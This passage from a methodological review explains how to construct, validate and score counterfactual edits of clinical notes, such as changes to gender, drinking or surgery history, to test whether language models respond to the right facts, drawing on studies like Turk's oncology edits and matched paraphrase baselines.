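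A code determines the form of an edit but not whether the correct answer changes, so people had to label each result. The original answer still applied in 40% to 63% of cases, depending on the task, and a tester can use those as answer-preserving edits. Labelling took about 70% less effort than writing edits by hand. But Polyjuice often changed things that didn't matter much. In a pilot on two of the three tasks, Wu and colleagues found that random edits might be no better as training data than the same number of ordinary examples, so they placed the blanks on chosen patterns, such as prepositions. *TIGTEC* (2023) also criticizes Polyjuice for needing existing edited pairs to learn from, which many classification tasks lack.

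Current language models can make the edits from a written instruction, without such pairs. Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, had OpenAI's gpt-5-mini make minimal changes to the first sentence of a sentence pair so that a different label applied. Two models, gpt-5-mini and Google's gemini-2.5-flash, then judged each edit, and the pipeline kept only the edits that both accepted. It produced 14,631 edited training examples. Kaushik and colleagues' editors needed four minutes per sentence, and at that rate these examples would have taken about 975 hours.

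One of the two judges was the model that had written the edits. *Truth or Twist?* (2025) notes that this arrangement has become common and argues that checking whether the label has really changed takes true labels and human judgement. The usual score for such edits can't check this either, because it counts an edit as valid if the prediction of the model under study changes. *iFlip* (2026), a method that refines edits through repeated feedback, uses this score. It suits work that aims to explain what affects a model's prediction, but it would be circular in a test for surface cues, because removing the beer would count as a valid answer-changing edit whenever the removal wrongly changed the model's prediction.

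Human judges have found model-written edits mostly plausible but often too large. In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025), GPT-4o-mini inserted errors into research papers at about two minutes per edit. Annotators agreed that 90.2% of the edits damaged the paper's soundness, as intended, and judged 91.3% plausible but only 79.4% minimal. *Beyond Accuracy* had models make the smallest realistic change to a medical case, and "too dramatic" is one of its four categories of failed edit.

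Models also tend to add details that are typical of medical text. *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026) had twelve models rewrite patients' own accounts of their illness in a clinical style. An age that was missing from the account appeared in 34% of the rewrites, with a median error of eight years. A vital sign, lab value or dose that the patient had not mentioned appeared in up to 29%, depending on the style of the account. Standard denials such as "no known drug allergies" were also common. Invention rates ranged from 5% for Google's gemma-3-12b-it to 39% for Mistral's Ministral-8B. About 12% of the invented values matched the MedQA question behind the account, so the models seem to have occasionally recalled the question.

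When language models rephrase real notes, omitted facts can be a bigger problem than invented ones. *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs* (Liu, Soni and Nguyen, 2026) used three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to rephrase 4.6 million MIMIC notes, and used Gemini 2.5 to check a small sample. The original notes supported about 90% of the claims in the Llama-3.1 versions, but those versions kept only 59% of the original facts, and only 31% for notes of more than 2,000 words. Rephrasing in chunks of about 150 words raised the share of facts kept to 79% but lowered the share of supported claims to 87%, partly because the model lacked relevant context from other chunks.

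These are small models from 2024, and stronger ones may leave out less. But changing one fact doesn't require a model to rewrite a whole discharge summary. A tester can show the model the entire note, have it rewrite only the passages that mention the cue, and copy the rest unchanged.

### How small an edit should be

Making the smallest possible edit helps show what caused a difference in the model's answers. If two notes differ only in the patient's drinking, the drinking must explain any systematic difference between the answers, but if the notes also differ in length, tone and a statement about smoking, those changes could also explain it.

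The argument against very small edits is that they often produce odd sentences or fail to change the meaning. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier program that swapped single words to reverse a scathing film review. The program replaced "amazing" with "unimpressive", but "amazing" had been sarcastic, so the review was still scathing.

Their own program allows larger changes. It picks out a sentence's topic words, such as "film" and "source material". A GPT-2 model trained only on positive reviews, or only on negative ones, then writes a new sentence that should include those words. In one example, a player who "can't wait to buy" a PS2 game becomes one who "can't recommend it". The results were more fluent than Kaushik and colleagues' human edits by an automatic measure, but much further from the originals. The average edit distance was 48 for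 one variant and 89 for another, compared with 20 for the human edits.

Adding these freer edits to the training data generally produced better classifiers than adding automatic word swaps. The comparison with human edits was closer than the paper's summary suggests. With equal amounts of data, human edits gave higher accuracy on Twitter posts (80.3%, versus 78.9% for the better of the two variants), the two kinds tied on Amazon reviews, and the freer edits were 0.4 points ahead on Yelp.

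Howard and colleagues also found that, among their own edits, the ones closer to the original gave better results on most tests, and that dropping the required words made the results worse. They conclude that the best degree of similarity lies somewhere between a minimal edit and an unconstrained rewrite. But in a random sample, only about half of the edits from the closer variant had changed the sentiment, so they consider the edits too unreliable for a test set. Training can tolerate some wrong labels, but in a test each one makes a correct answer count as an error.

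Rephrasing a passage before editing it can keep the text fluent and the difference between versions small. In *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026) studied whether a diagnosis that one model wrongly introduces in a note reappears in another model's summary of the hospital stay. The first model created the control text by rephrasing a passage without changing its meaning. It then added an unconfirmed diagnosis to the rephrased passage. Both texts therefore have the model's style and differ only in the added diagnosis.

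The length of the addition still mattered. Among added diagnoses that often accompany the patient's main one, 24.6% reappeared in the summaries when Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B wrote the additions, compared with 10.2% when one of Nvidia's Nemotron models wrote them. Nemotron's additions were much shorter, and additions of similar length reappeared at similar rates. The choice of editing model can so more than double a measured effect, which is a good reason to record how many words each edit changes.

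### What templates gain and lose

A template guarantees a minimal edit, since only the value in the slot changes, and its designer can set the expected answer for every value in advance. But it may produce sentences that people would never write.

Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues (2026), in *Template-Based Probes Are Imperfect Lenses for Counterfactual Bias Evaluation in LLMs*, found that this can distort a measurement. Their texts are not clinical. One of their three sets consists of neutral job descriptions with a racial adjective added, as in "A White cartoonist is …". They trained ten models to label sentences as positive, neutral or negative, and computed for each racial group

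gap = FPR(group) − average FPR over the six groups,

where FPR is the false positive rate, here the share of positive or neutral sentences that a model called negative. On a set of more varied templates, the gap for "White" was significantly above zero for most of the models. On the job descriptions, every model called the White versions positive less often than average. Models that received a prompt instead of extra training showed a similar pattern on the varied templates.

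Kohankhaki and colleagues suspect that the models appear biased against white people because of *markedness*, not actual bias. Writers in English often mention a person's race when the person is not white and leave it out otherwise, so "a White cartoonist" is an unusual phrase, and the models may be reacting to that. A proper test of this conjecture would require training a language model from scratch on text that mentions race consistently, and the main experiments include no comparison with natural sentences. But if the conjecture is right, a template that swaps "Black" for "White" changes both the group and how unusual the sentence is.

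One suggested remedy is to add a version that does not mention race. A clinical test would compare "54-year-old Black man", "54-year-old white man" and "54-year-old man". If adding "white" changes the answer as much as replacing "white" with "Black" does, the model may be reacting more to the mention of race than to which race is mentioned. The version without race is not a perfect baseline, since a model may still assume a race. Hospitals may also differ in when their notes mention race.

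Another option is to use both original notes and template versions, and check whether they give the same result. *DeVisE* (2025), a clinical test set, contains hospital notes in both forms. Each of its 166,731 edited copies changes one demographic fact or vital sign.

### Difficulties particular to clinical notes

The same fact can appear in a patient's triage note, history, plan and discharge summary, and clinicians copy text from one note into the next. The fact may also appear under several names, as alcohol did in the invented note. Before editing, the tester should therefore list every mention in the record, including abbreviations and indirect signs such as thiamine. Afterwards, a file-comparison tool can show what changed. *DeVisE* used one to flag unintended changes for human review.

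Their work also shows where rule-based substitution is safe. They took age, sex and other demographic facts from the structured part of the record, and manual checks found no errors in those replacements. For vital signs, a language model first had to find the values in the notes, and about 5% of those were wrong.

Findings also depend on one another. Suppose an edit raises a patient's heart rate from 80 to 140. If the examination still records a "regular rate", the note contradicts itself, and the right answer becomes unclear. If the editor also changes the examination, the ECG and the treatment, the note is consistent, but a change in the model's answer could come from any of those edits. A tester who wants to know whether a model uses the recorded heart rate should pick notes in which nothing else depends on it. To find out whether the model recognises a fast heart rate at all, the tester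 should change everything that goes with it and treat the group of findings as the edited factor.

Models that edit notes have trouble with shorthand and removed identifiers. In the rephrasing study, Liu and colleagues found that models sometimes mistook blood pressure values for breathing rates. The models also sometimes made up names and dates, although MIMIC has blanks in place of the real ones. If one text in a pair has a name and the other has a blank, the pair contains an unintended edit.

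Finally, the rules for using patient data limit the choice of model. Researchers get MIMIC through PhysioNet, a repository that requires credentials and a data-use agreement. To comply with the agreement, Liu and colleagues ran every model in the experiment with added diagnoses on their own computers and left the most capable commercial models for later work. The rephrasing team also rewrote the notes with local models, but used Gemini for fact-checking through a Google cloud service that they describe as compliant with PhysioNet's guidelines. A tester who cannot arrange such access has to edit with smaller open models and check more of their output by hand. The rules still apply to rephrased notes because, as the team points out, a version based on a real note lacks the privacy protection that people associate with synthetic text. Testers can give any model invented cases and templates that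 contain no patient data.

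## Checking the edited notes

Suppose an editor changes the social history from beer drinking to cocaine use but overlooks the line "no history of drug use" in the plan. If a model still answers "none", its answer counts as wrong even though the line in the plan supports it.

Before using a pair, the tester should check that only the intended passages changed, that the edit changed the meaning as planned, that the rest of the record is consistent with the edit, that the case is medically possible, and that clinicians agree on the new correct answer. Doing the checks in this order saves work, because a program can do the first on every pair in seconds, while the last takes clinicians' time. The tester should also check reworded control texts, since a paraphrase can accidentally change the meaning.

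### Only the intended passages changed

The tester runs each pair through a file-comparison tool and rejects or repairs any pair that differs outside the passages marked for editing. The model-written version of the beer drinker's note would fail because of its added "No loss of consciousness" and its statement about smoking.

Editing rules can also prevent stray changes. *Counterfactual Self-Evolving Agents for Evidence-Grounded Reasoning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) requires each edit to quote the exact passage it replaces. Mechanical checks confirm that the passage appears word for word in the record, and only once. The rules allow several replacements when the record repeats a fact or when a conflicting statement must also change. Of 636 records, 626 passed construction and checking.

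Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, use a similar safeguard. They plant errors in medical answers written by a language model to test whether the usual scoring rubrics detect them. The model that plants an error must list each change it made, and a program then tries to rebuild the altered answer from the original and the listed changes. If the result doesn't match, the model gets one more attempt, and the pipeline discards the pair if that also fails.

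### The edit changed the meaning as planned

A program can confirm that an edit changed the wording of a note, but not that it changed the fact recorded there. If an editor replaces "Denies drug use" with "Denies current drug use", the new sentence doesn't rule out past use, so the correct label could be "none" or "past". The best test is to show the edited text by itself to people who don't know what the editor intended, and ask them what it means.

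*Concept-Aware Learning Framework for Detecting Common Symptoms in Social Media Text* (Van Supranes, Peng and colleagues, 2026) used this method on short, tweet-like messages, where the task was to identify those that report a current symptom. GPT-5 edited one attribute at a time: how directly the message gives evidence of the symptom, when the symptom occurred, whether the person has recovered, or how uncertain the writer is. GPT-5 also scored the results from 1 to 7 for accuracy of the edit, naturalness and consistency. The team kept a set of related messages only if every message scored at least 5 on all three, which left 387 sets.

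Two researchers with a background in language processing then reviewed 100 sampled texts for each attribute. Both identified the intended attribute in 98 texts for recovery, 95 for timing, 74 for uncertainty and 73 for evidence. At least one identified it in more than 90 texts for every attribute, so the lower figures mostly come from texts where only one researcher did. Uncertainty was hard to identify partly because of the labelling rules, which count "I think I have fever. Is this real?" as a report of fever but not "If I stay up late, I'll get a fever". Many ordinary sentences fall between these two examples.

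A final manual review cut the 387 sets to 337. The rejected sets included messages such as "I pretend to have influenza" and one about whether dogs get stuffy noses. GPT-5 had passed all 50. The raters were not clinicians, which would be a problem for discharge summaries but matters little for messages about a runny nose.

*Beyond Accuracy* used the model under test instead of a human reader to check the edits. Six models each tried to edit 150 MedQA questions so that a different target answer, chosen in advance, would become correct. Each model then answered its own edited questions. An edit counted as valid if the model gave the target answer and the change was plausible and small. Only 228 of 900 edits passed. Of the 672 failures, 385 did not lead the model to give the target answer, 175 changed too much, 104 restated the target answer without changing the clinical facts, and 8 had an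 unreadable format.

The 385 cases are difficult to interpret because some reflect bad edits and others bad answers. In one case, the patient was a young man whose findings point to Crohn's disease, and the question asked which biopsy finding would be most specific for his condition. GPT-4o mini was supposed to edit the note so that "neutrophilic inflammation of the crypts" became the correct answer. It only changed the man to a woman, so its original answer, granulomas, was still right when it gave it again. The study had used the first other option on the list as the target, so some questions may have had no small edit that would work.

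The share of valid edits ranged from 10.0% for a DeepSeek model to 63.3% for Google's MedGemma 27B. That gap could mean MedGemma writes better edits, or that it more readily gives the answer it has just argued for. No clinician looked at the edits, so the figures don't show which explanation is right.

### The rest of the record agrees

*Incomplete propagation* occurs when an edit changes a fact in one place but leaves other passages that imply the old version. In the rule-based edit of the beer drinker's note, for example, the man no longer drank but still smelled of alcohol and received thiamine.

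The tester searches the edited record for each item on the list of mentions they made before editing, then reads every remaining sentence that bears on the fact. A language model can do a first pass. Farrow and colleagues have their judge model list all other sentences that touch on the altered fact, and the edit fails if any of them still asserts the old version.

*Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) studied systems that decide whether a patient qualifies for a clinical trial. When a system rejected a patient, GPT-5 edited the patient's chart so that the stated reasons for rejection no longer applied. In a separate step, GPT-5 checked that the edit had dealt with those reasons, left other relevant facts alone, created no new ground for rejection, and made clinical sense. It accepted 4,143 of 5,170 edited charts.

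A clinician then reviewed 118 of the accepted charts, with the changes highlighted, and found 93 valid. In 14 charts the stated reason for rejection was still there, 12 did not make clinical sense, and 4 contained a new reason for rejection (some had more than one fault). So about a fifth of the reviewed edits were faulty, even though a strong model had approved them. Only one clinician reviewed the charts, so we don't know how often a second would have agreed.

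Faults were also more common in charts on which the system being tested did not change its decision. The stated reason for rejection remained in 11 of 57 of these charts, compared with 3 of 61 on which the system did change its decision. Some of the systems' apparent failures to respond were therefore reasonable, because the charts had not really changed. An audit of only the changed decisions would have missed most of these faults. This audit sampled both groups, and the clinician did not know which group a chart came from.

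### The case is medically possible

An edited record can be consistent and still describe a patient who could not exist, such as a man with an ectopic pregnancy. Simple rules catch the obvious cases, but someone with medical training has to look for the rest.

*Beyond Accuracy* shows what can happen without such rules. In a second test, a program put an opening such as "A 45-year-old Black male presents with" before each question, in six combinations of race and sex. The program was meant to keep the patient's age if the question opened with one and to use 45 otherwise, so it could put a 45-year-old in front of a case about a newborn. One question about double vision began "A 45-year-old white male presents with a 25-year-old woman". MedGemma changed its answer on four of the six versions of that question, and an automated judge attributed two of the changes to stereotyping.

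Across all six models, 1,097 of 5,400 answers differed from the answer given without a prefix. The authors call the test a stress test and say it does not isolate the effect of race or sex. They did not rerun it with other ages, so it is unclear how many answers changed because the case was garbled.

Automated judges are also weak at this check. In the first test, a judge model (GPT-4o mini for 837 of the 900 edits) rated how realistic each change was. The study classified none of the failures as implausible, so the check gives little reassurance that the edits were realistic.

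Another approach is to ask whether experts can tell edited records from real ones. In *Improving Rare Medication Recommendation with Counterfactual Data Augmentation and Large Language Models* (2026), a licensed expert and several language models could not consistently tell 50 edited records from 50 original ones. The records contained structured lists of diagnoses, procedures and medications, which are easier to imitate than a clinician's prose. A record can also look ordinary without supporting the answer the editor intended.

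### Clinicians agree on the new correct answer

For the last check, at least two clinicians read the edited note and independently decide on the correct answer. They should not see the intended answer or any model's answer. It also helps to give the original and the edited note to different people, as Gourabathina and colleagues did, so that nobody answers by spotting the edit.

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of notes on which two clinicians give the same answer. That can be misleading, because two people who answer "yes" to nearly everything will agree most of the time whatever the notes say. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

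κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which the two clinicians agreed, and pₑ is the share expected by chance if each clinician had given each answer just as often, but without regard to the case. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

In *OpenMTB-Audit* (2026), two oncologists labelled 50 cases of the kind that go to a molecular tumour board, a meeting where specialists choose cancer treatments based partly on genetic tests. One oncologist matched the reference labels on all 50 cases and the other on 34, so the two agreed with each other on 68%. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.553, implying a chance agreement of about 28%. This kappa is "moderate" on a widely used scale.

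Farrow and colleagues had 12 reviewers, including five doctors, judge whether planted errors would change a patient's diagnosis or management. Two reviewers judged each of 117 pairs and agreed on 81 (69%), nearly the same share as the oncologists. But the reviewers answered "yes" 80.3% of the time, and two people answering "yes" at random at that rate would agree on 68.4% of the pairs (0.803² + 0.197²). Kappa calculated from these figures is only about 0.03.

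A low kappa does not mean the planted errors were trivial. The published figures are consistent with 76 pairs on which both reviewers said "yes", 5 on which both said "no" and 36 on which they disagreed. When nearly all the edits are sound, kappa is low unless the reviewers pick out the same few bad ones. A tester should therefore report the counts along with kappa and keep the pairs that both reviewers approved.

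The reasons for disagreement also show which cases a written rule could settle. The two oncologists in *OpenMTB-Audit* disagreed on 16 cases. In 7 of them, information was missing, and one oncologist insisted on knowing the patient's general fitness and earlier treatment while the other accepted the genetic evidence alone. A written rule about missing information would settle such cases in advance. Another 3 cases concerned the best treatment for one genetic type of lung cancer, which a labelling rule can't settle because the oncologists held different medical opinions.

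Agreement rises when clinicians can reconsider their judgements, but it becomes harder to interpret. For the clinical-trial study, a clinician judged 32 unedited cases, chosen to include many difficult ones, and at first disagreed with the reference label on 15. After reading the reasoning behind the labels, the clinician changed 4 verdicts, kept 1 and called the other 10 ambiguous. Agreement was 96.9% if the ambiguous cases counted as agreement and 81.3% if they counted as half, and would be 66% if they counted as disagreement. The independent first judgements are better evidence of whether a case has one correct answer.

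### Turk's oncology edits

Turk's May 2026 study, which introduced the Causal Sensitivity Score, shows how checking the edits in this way can change a striking result. Turk made five kinds of edit to 224 tumour-board cases. Two altered a biomarker (a measurable feature, such as a gene mutation, that guides the choice of drug), either by reversing its result or by removing it. The other three recorded that an earlier treatment had failed, changed whether the patient had had surgery, or changed the stage of the cancer.

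For each edit, Turk specified in advance how the recommended treatment should change. A model scored 1 for changing its recommendation in that direction, 0.5 for a partial change and 0 otherwise. GPT-5.4 judged the answers of five of the six models, and Claude Opus 4.7 judged GPT-5.4's answers.

The ranking by this score looked nearly opposite to a ranking by how much of an expert treatment list each model reproduced. The model that did worst on the expert lists scored highest for sensitivity to edits. No model scored above 17.2% on the surgery edits, which Turk called a universal safety blind spot.

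The evidence that the two rankings are opposite is weak. Their correlation was −0.49, on a scale where −1 means exactly reversed, but with only six models the p-value was 0.36. If the rankings were unrelated, a correlation at least this strong in either direction would occur more than a third of the time. The models ranked second to fourth were also only 1.2 percentage points apart.

GPT-5.4 came last with 30.9%, 8.5 points behind the next model, but the size of that gap depended partly on the judge. Opus was a stricter judge than GPT-5.4, and when Opus judged all six models, the gap shrank to 2.7 points, though the order stayed the same. The results show that a good score on expert lists doesn't guarantee sensitivity to edits, but they don't show that models with higher scores on those lists tend to be less sensitive.

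The surgery result has a different problem, in the edits themselves. Turk made them with text patterns and dropped 73 of the 862 planned edits because the pattern matched nothing and left the record unchanged. Of the remaining 789, 306 concerned surgery. Three annotators with medical backgrounds then reviewed a sample of 100 rows, each containing one edit and one model's response to it. They found 37 medically incoherent, including 29 of the 49 surgery rows. A typical faulty edit added an operation meant to cure the patient to the chart of someone whose cancer had already spread. A model that noticed the problem and kept its recommendation the same scored 0.

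The edits also did not always carry through to the rest of the record. Deleting the entry for an operation could leave visit notes that still described the patient as "post-op". Turk acknowledges this but has not measured how often it happened. A model that still treated such a patient as having had surgery also scored 0, even though much of the record supported that conclusion.

Turk replies that the failure persists on the coherent rows, which are those that none of the three annotators objected to. Five of the six models scored no higher on these rows than on all the sampled surgery rows. The table gives the scores in per cent.

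| Model | Surgery rows sampled | Coherent rows | Judge model, all rows | Judge model, coherent rows | Annotators, coherent rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 8 | 3 | 31.3 | 33.3 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 8 | 4 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 0 |
| Grok 4.20 | 8 | 5 | 12.5 | 10.0 | 40.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9 | 4 | 5.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 8 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only 20 coherent rows remain, between one and five for each model. Their average score is 10%, about the same as for the full 49. This partly supports Turk, since it suggests that impossible operations are not the only reason for the low scores. But one answer from Claude Sonnet and three from GPT-5.4 are too few to support a claim about every model. The judge model and the annotators also both reached 10%, but the judge gave half of its credit to GPT-5.4 mini, while the annotators gave all of theirs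 to Grok. Over the full sample of 100 rows, the judge's score matched the annotators' majority in 69.

The coherent rows may have other faults. An annotator who found a patient's history medically possible may not have searched the record for leftover mentions of the old surgery. The expected answers had not passed the last check either, because Turk wrote the rules alone and no independent clinician had vetted them. The cautious conclusion is that these models scored low on a small number of plausible surgery edits. The 17.2% ceiling should not count as a measure of how well they use a patient's surgical history.

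In a further experiment on 100 of the surgery edits, Turk gave the models a tool for reading the record one section at a time. Five of the six models improved by 2.5 to 20.3 percentage points. Claude Sonnet gained the most, rising from 7.0% to 27.3%. GPT-5.4 stayed at 5.0%, even though it opened the section on procedures about as often as the others. Turk concludes that GPT-5.4 found the relevant information but failed to act on it.

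The improvements show that at least some of the surgery edits can produce the expected change, and that the models' low scores on the whole record are partly due to how they read it. The conclusion about GPT-5.4 is less secure, because the experiment used edits from the same faulty family, and a model that reads section by section could easily come across a leftover "post-op" or a metastasis that rules out the operation.

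Turk plans to stop inserting curative operations into the charts of patients with metastatic cancer. A model that points out an incoherent case and leaves its recommendation unchanged would get half credit. Half credit would still penalise a correct response, so removing such pairs from the test would be better. Turk proposes a separate audit for leftover mentions of surgery, which neither change addresses.

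## Measuring the effect of an edit

Once the pairs have passed their checks, the tester runs the model on both texts of each pair and counts how often the answer changes. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped all the gendered words in 919 MedQA questions about diagnosis in which the patient's gender should not matter. An 8-billion-parameter model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer on 14.9% of the questions (about 137). By itself, that figure is easy to misread as clear evidence of gender bias.

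The team then kept the gender the same and had GPT-5.2 paraphrase one randomly chosen sentence in each question. The tested model changed its answer on 14.1% of the questions, or about 130. Swapping the gender changed only about seven more answers than paraphrasing, which should not have changed any.

Some of the 137 changes may still be due to gender, since the two edits may have affected different questions. But a model this sensitive to wording would change many answers after a gender swap even if gender made no difference. A 70-billion-parameter model of the same family changed fewer answers, 7.4% after the gender swap (about 68) and 6.0% after the paraphrase (about 55). Gender may have had a small effect of its own in that model.

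### Why an edit is a compound treatment

Replacing "male" with "female" changes the patient's gender, but the new word may also be rarer or fit the rest of the sentence less well, and a model can react to any of these changes. The main gender swap in *EQUITRIAGE* also changed the patient's first name. To separate the two effects, *EQUITRIAGE* added a version that changed only the gender ("Keisha, 59-year-old male") and another that changed only the name, from Keisha to Aaliyah. A man called Keisha is unusual, and the name may still suggest a woman, so even the gender-only version does not fully isolate the effect of gender.

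Medical statisticians know this problem from treatments that come in several versions. VanderWeele and Hernan (2011), in *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment*, use the example of an operation that any of three surgeons might perform. Write Y(a, k) for a patient's outcome under treatment a in version k, here surgery by surgeon k. The versions don't matter if

Y(a, k) = Y(a, k′) for every patient and all versions k and k′.

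This condition is called *treatment variation irrelevance*. If it fails, "the effect of surgery" has no single value for a patient, because the outcome depends on who operates.

A text can also express the same fact in many ways. *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (2018) gives the example of a candidate's military service. Likewise, a tester could turn the beer drinker's note into a non-drinker's by writing "Does not drink", "Denies EtOH" or "Teetotal". If a model responds differently to these phrases, drinking has no single effect on its answer. Yang and colleagues therefore call every edit a *compound treatment*, meaning that it combines the factor the tester wants to change with the words that express it.

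VanderWeele and Hernan discuss two ways of dealing with a treatment that has multiple versions, such as surgery performed by different surgeons. Researchers can estimate the effect for each surgeon separately, or estimate an average over the surgeons whom patients would actually get. Similarly, a tester can report a result for each phrasing of an edit, or average over several phrasings that clinicians really use. Both approaches require more edited texts, and neither shows how much an unrelated change of wording would have changed the model's output.

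### Building a matched paraphrase baseline

Yang and colleagues measure that reaction directly. Their *matched paraphrase baseline* is the effect of a meaning-preserving rewording that changes about as many tokens as the edit under test. They compare it to a placebo. The procedure has four steps:

1. Measure the edit. Count the fewest token insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn the original into the edited text, and divide by the number of tokens in the original.
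2. Ask a language model to paraphrase the original, keeping its meaning and changing the same share of tokens.
3. Measure the paraphrase and send the figure back to the language model, for up to 50 attempts, until the share is within half a percentage point of the target. If no attempt gets that close, keep the nearest one below the target.
4. Run the model under test on the original, the edited text and the paraphrase with the same settings. Then compare the change from original to edited text with the change from original to paraphrase.

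One of the texts is a 58-token message from a 28-year-old woman whose arms sometimes hurt when she sneezes. Swapping her gender changes one token, or 1.7% of the message. The matched paraphrase also changes one token, describing the ache as "fairly intense" instead of "somewhat intense".

To find out whether the matching matters, the researchers paraphrased 100 triage cases at five levels, changing 5% to 60% of the tokens, and gave the paraphrases to Llama-3.1-8B. The flip rate rose from 6% with the lightest paraphrases to 14% with the heaviest on whether the patient could manage at home, and from 5% to 13% on whether the patient needed a visit. It stayed flat on a third question, about tests and referrals, but the model answered "yes" to that question in 99 of the 100 original cases, which left little room for change.

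A mismatched baseline can therefore mislead in either direction. If a gender swap changes 3% of the tokens and the paraphrase changes 20%, the paraphrase's larger effect could hide a real effect of gender. If a change of tone rewrites half the message and the control is one added sentence, the tone will probably look important whatever it expresses. The team tried a fixed sentence as a simpler control ("A family member came with me to the appointment"), but its length doesn't vary with the size of the edit.

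Matching works well for small edits and poorly for large ones. Of 157 paraphrases matched to edits of 5% of tokens or less, 153 came within half a point of the target. For edits of more than 20%, only 43 of 196 did, and the others fell short by 27.4 points on average. Some changes of tone made a message several times longer, and it is hard to lengthen a paraphrase that much without adding content. Because the paraphrases fell short, the large edits had an easier baseline to beat. This makes a null result for a large edit more credible, but a positive result needs more caution.

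Paraphrases can also change the clinical meaning. A "fairly intense" ache is arguably a little worse than a "somewhat intense" one, and a model might reasonably give it more weight. If so, some of the change measured in the baseline is a justified response to different information, and the baseline is too high. This makes the comparison conservative, so it will tend to miss real effects more often than it produces false ones.

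### Noise from repeated sampling

A model may also change its answer when the text stays the same. Language models usually pick each token at random according to its probability, and a setting called *temperature* controls how random the choice is. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran a clinical agent ten times on each of 16 invented cases without changing anything. The agent, probably based on Claude Haiku 4.5, triaged each patient, ordered tests, prescribed drugs and wrote up the case. When the researchers compared every pair of runs, 8.7% of the decisions differed.

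They call this rate the *instability floor*. It was 2.2% for sending a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for advising caution with controlled drugs, a decision for which the agent had no criteria. Across six models, the average floor ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%. Neither a model's developer nor its size predicted its average floor.

For a yes-or-no decision, the floor has an exact relation to the flip rate. Let p₀ be the probability of "yes" on the original text and p₁ the probability on the edited text. With one independent run on each, the expected flip rate is

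p₀(1 − p₁) + p₁(1 − p₀) = ½[2p₀(1 − p₀) + 2p₁(1 − p₁)] + (p₁ − p₀)².

The term with the factor ½ is the average of the two texts' floors. The edit's effect appears only as a square, so raising the probability of "yes" by 10 percentage points adds just one percentage point to the expected flip rate.

Measuring the floor only on the original text can also hide a large effect. Suppose an edit raises the probability of "yes" from 0.6 to 0.8. The floor on the original is 48%, but the expected flip rate between the two texts is only 44%, because the model is more consistent on the edited text. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the floor on both texts, separately for each decision.

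Setting the temperature to zero makes a model pick the most probable token each time. This removed all differences between repeated answers in three of the four models the researchers ran on their own computer. Answers from a model they reached through a commercial service still differed in 2.3% of comparisons, perhaps partly because such services process requests in changing batches, which can slightly alter the calculations. Also, if a hospital's system will run at a higher temperature, a test at zero measures behaviour that the hospital won't see.

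Repeated sampling measures how much of a flip rate is random, but not how much comes from rewording, because the text never changes. The matched paraphrase baseline covers both, since the paraphrased and edited texts go through the same sampling. When Yang and colleagues reanalysed a triage benchmark, 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model exceeded the sampling noise, but only 2 of those 14 also exceeded the paraphrase baseline. The two comparisons used different statistics, so the drop from 14 to 2 is not a precise measure of the effect of rewording.

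### Scoring the change

The flip rate is the simplest score. If f(xᵢ) is the model's answer to original text i and f(xᵢ′) its answer to the edited copy, then over N pairs

flip rate = (number of pairs with f(xᵢ) ≠ f(xᵢ′)) / N.

Not all studies use the term this way. *PSF-Med* (2026), which tests models that answer questions about medical images, counts a flip if any of several paraphrases changes the answer. If each of five paraphrases independently had a 10% chance of changing an answer, the flip rate under this definition would be 41%. The rate also depends on the comparison text. The comparison question in *Beyond Accuracy* had no demographic opening, so the 20.3% rate of changed answers includes the effect of adding any opening at all.

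The flip rate also does not count changes that leave the final answer the same. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.95 on the original note and 0.85 on the edited one. If it picks the more likely option, it answers "yes" both times, even though "no" has become three times as probable. Scores based on the probabilities capture this change.

The *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. If P(k) is the probability of answer k on the original text and Q(k) its probability on the edited text, then

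KL(P‖Q) = Σₖ P(k) ln[P(k) / Q(k)].

In the example, this is 0.95 × ln(0.95/0.85) + 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.15), or about 0.05. The unit is the nat because the formula uses natural logarithms. Identical probabilities give zero, and there is no upper limit. The order matters, since swapping the two probabilities, 0.95 and 0.85, gives about 0.07.

The *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, or JSD, removes that asymmetry by comparing both sets of probabilities with their average, M = ½(P + Q):

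JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M).

It ranges from 0 to 1 when logarithms are taken to base 2. The next table compares the example with a smaller shift that crosses the halfway mark.

| P("yes"), original → edited | Flip? | KL (nats) | JSD (base 2) | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 → 0.85 | No | 0.051 | 0.021 | −1.21 |
| 0.52 → 0.48 | Yes | 0.003 | 0.001 | −0.16 |

The flip rate counts the second change and misses the first, although the KL divergence of the first is about 16 times as large.

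Neither divergence shows the direction of a change. For that, Yang and colleagues use the *log-odds*, ln[P(yes) / P(no)], in the last column. In a gender study, let dᵢ be +1 if the edit turns a man into a woman and −1 if it turns a woman into a man. Let Δᵢ be the log-odds on the edited text minus the log-odds on the paraphrase. They then fit the regression

Δᵢ = β dᵢ + εᵢ,

where εᵢ is whatever the edit's direction doesn't explain. The *signed regression coefficient* β is the average shift towards "yes" when the patient becomes a woman. If the log-odds fall by 0.6 in one case where a man becomes a woman and rise by 0.4 in one where a woman becomes a man, β is −0.5. When the two directions are equally common, any general drift caused by rewording cancels out.

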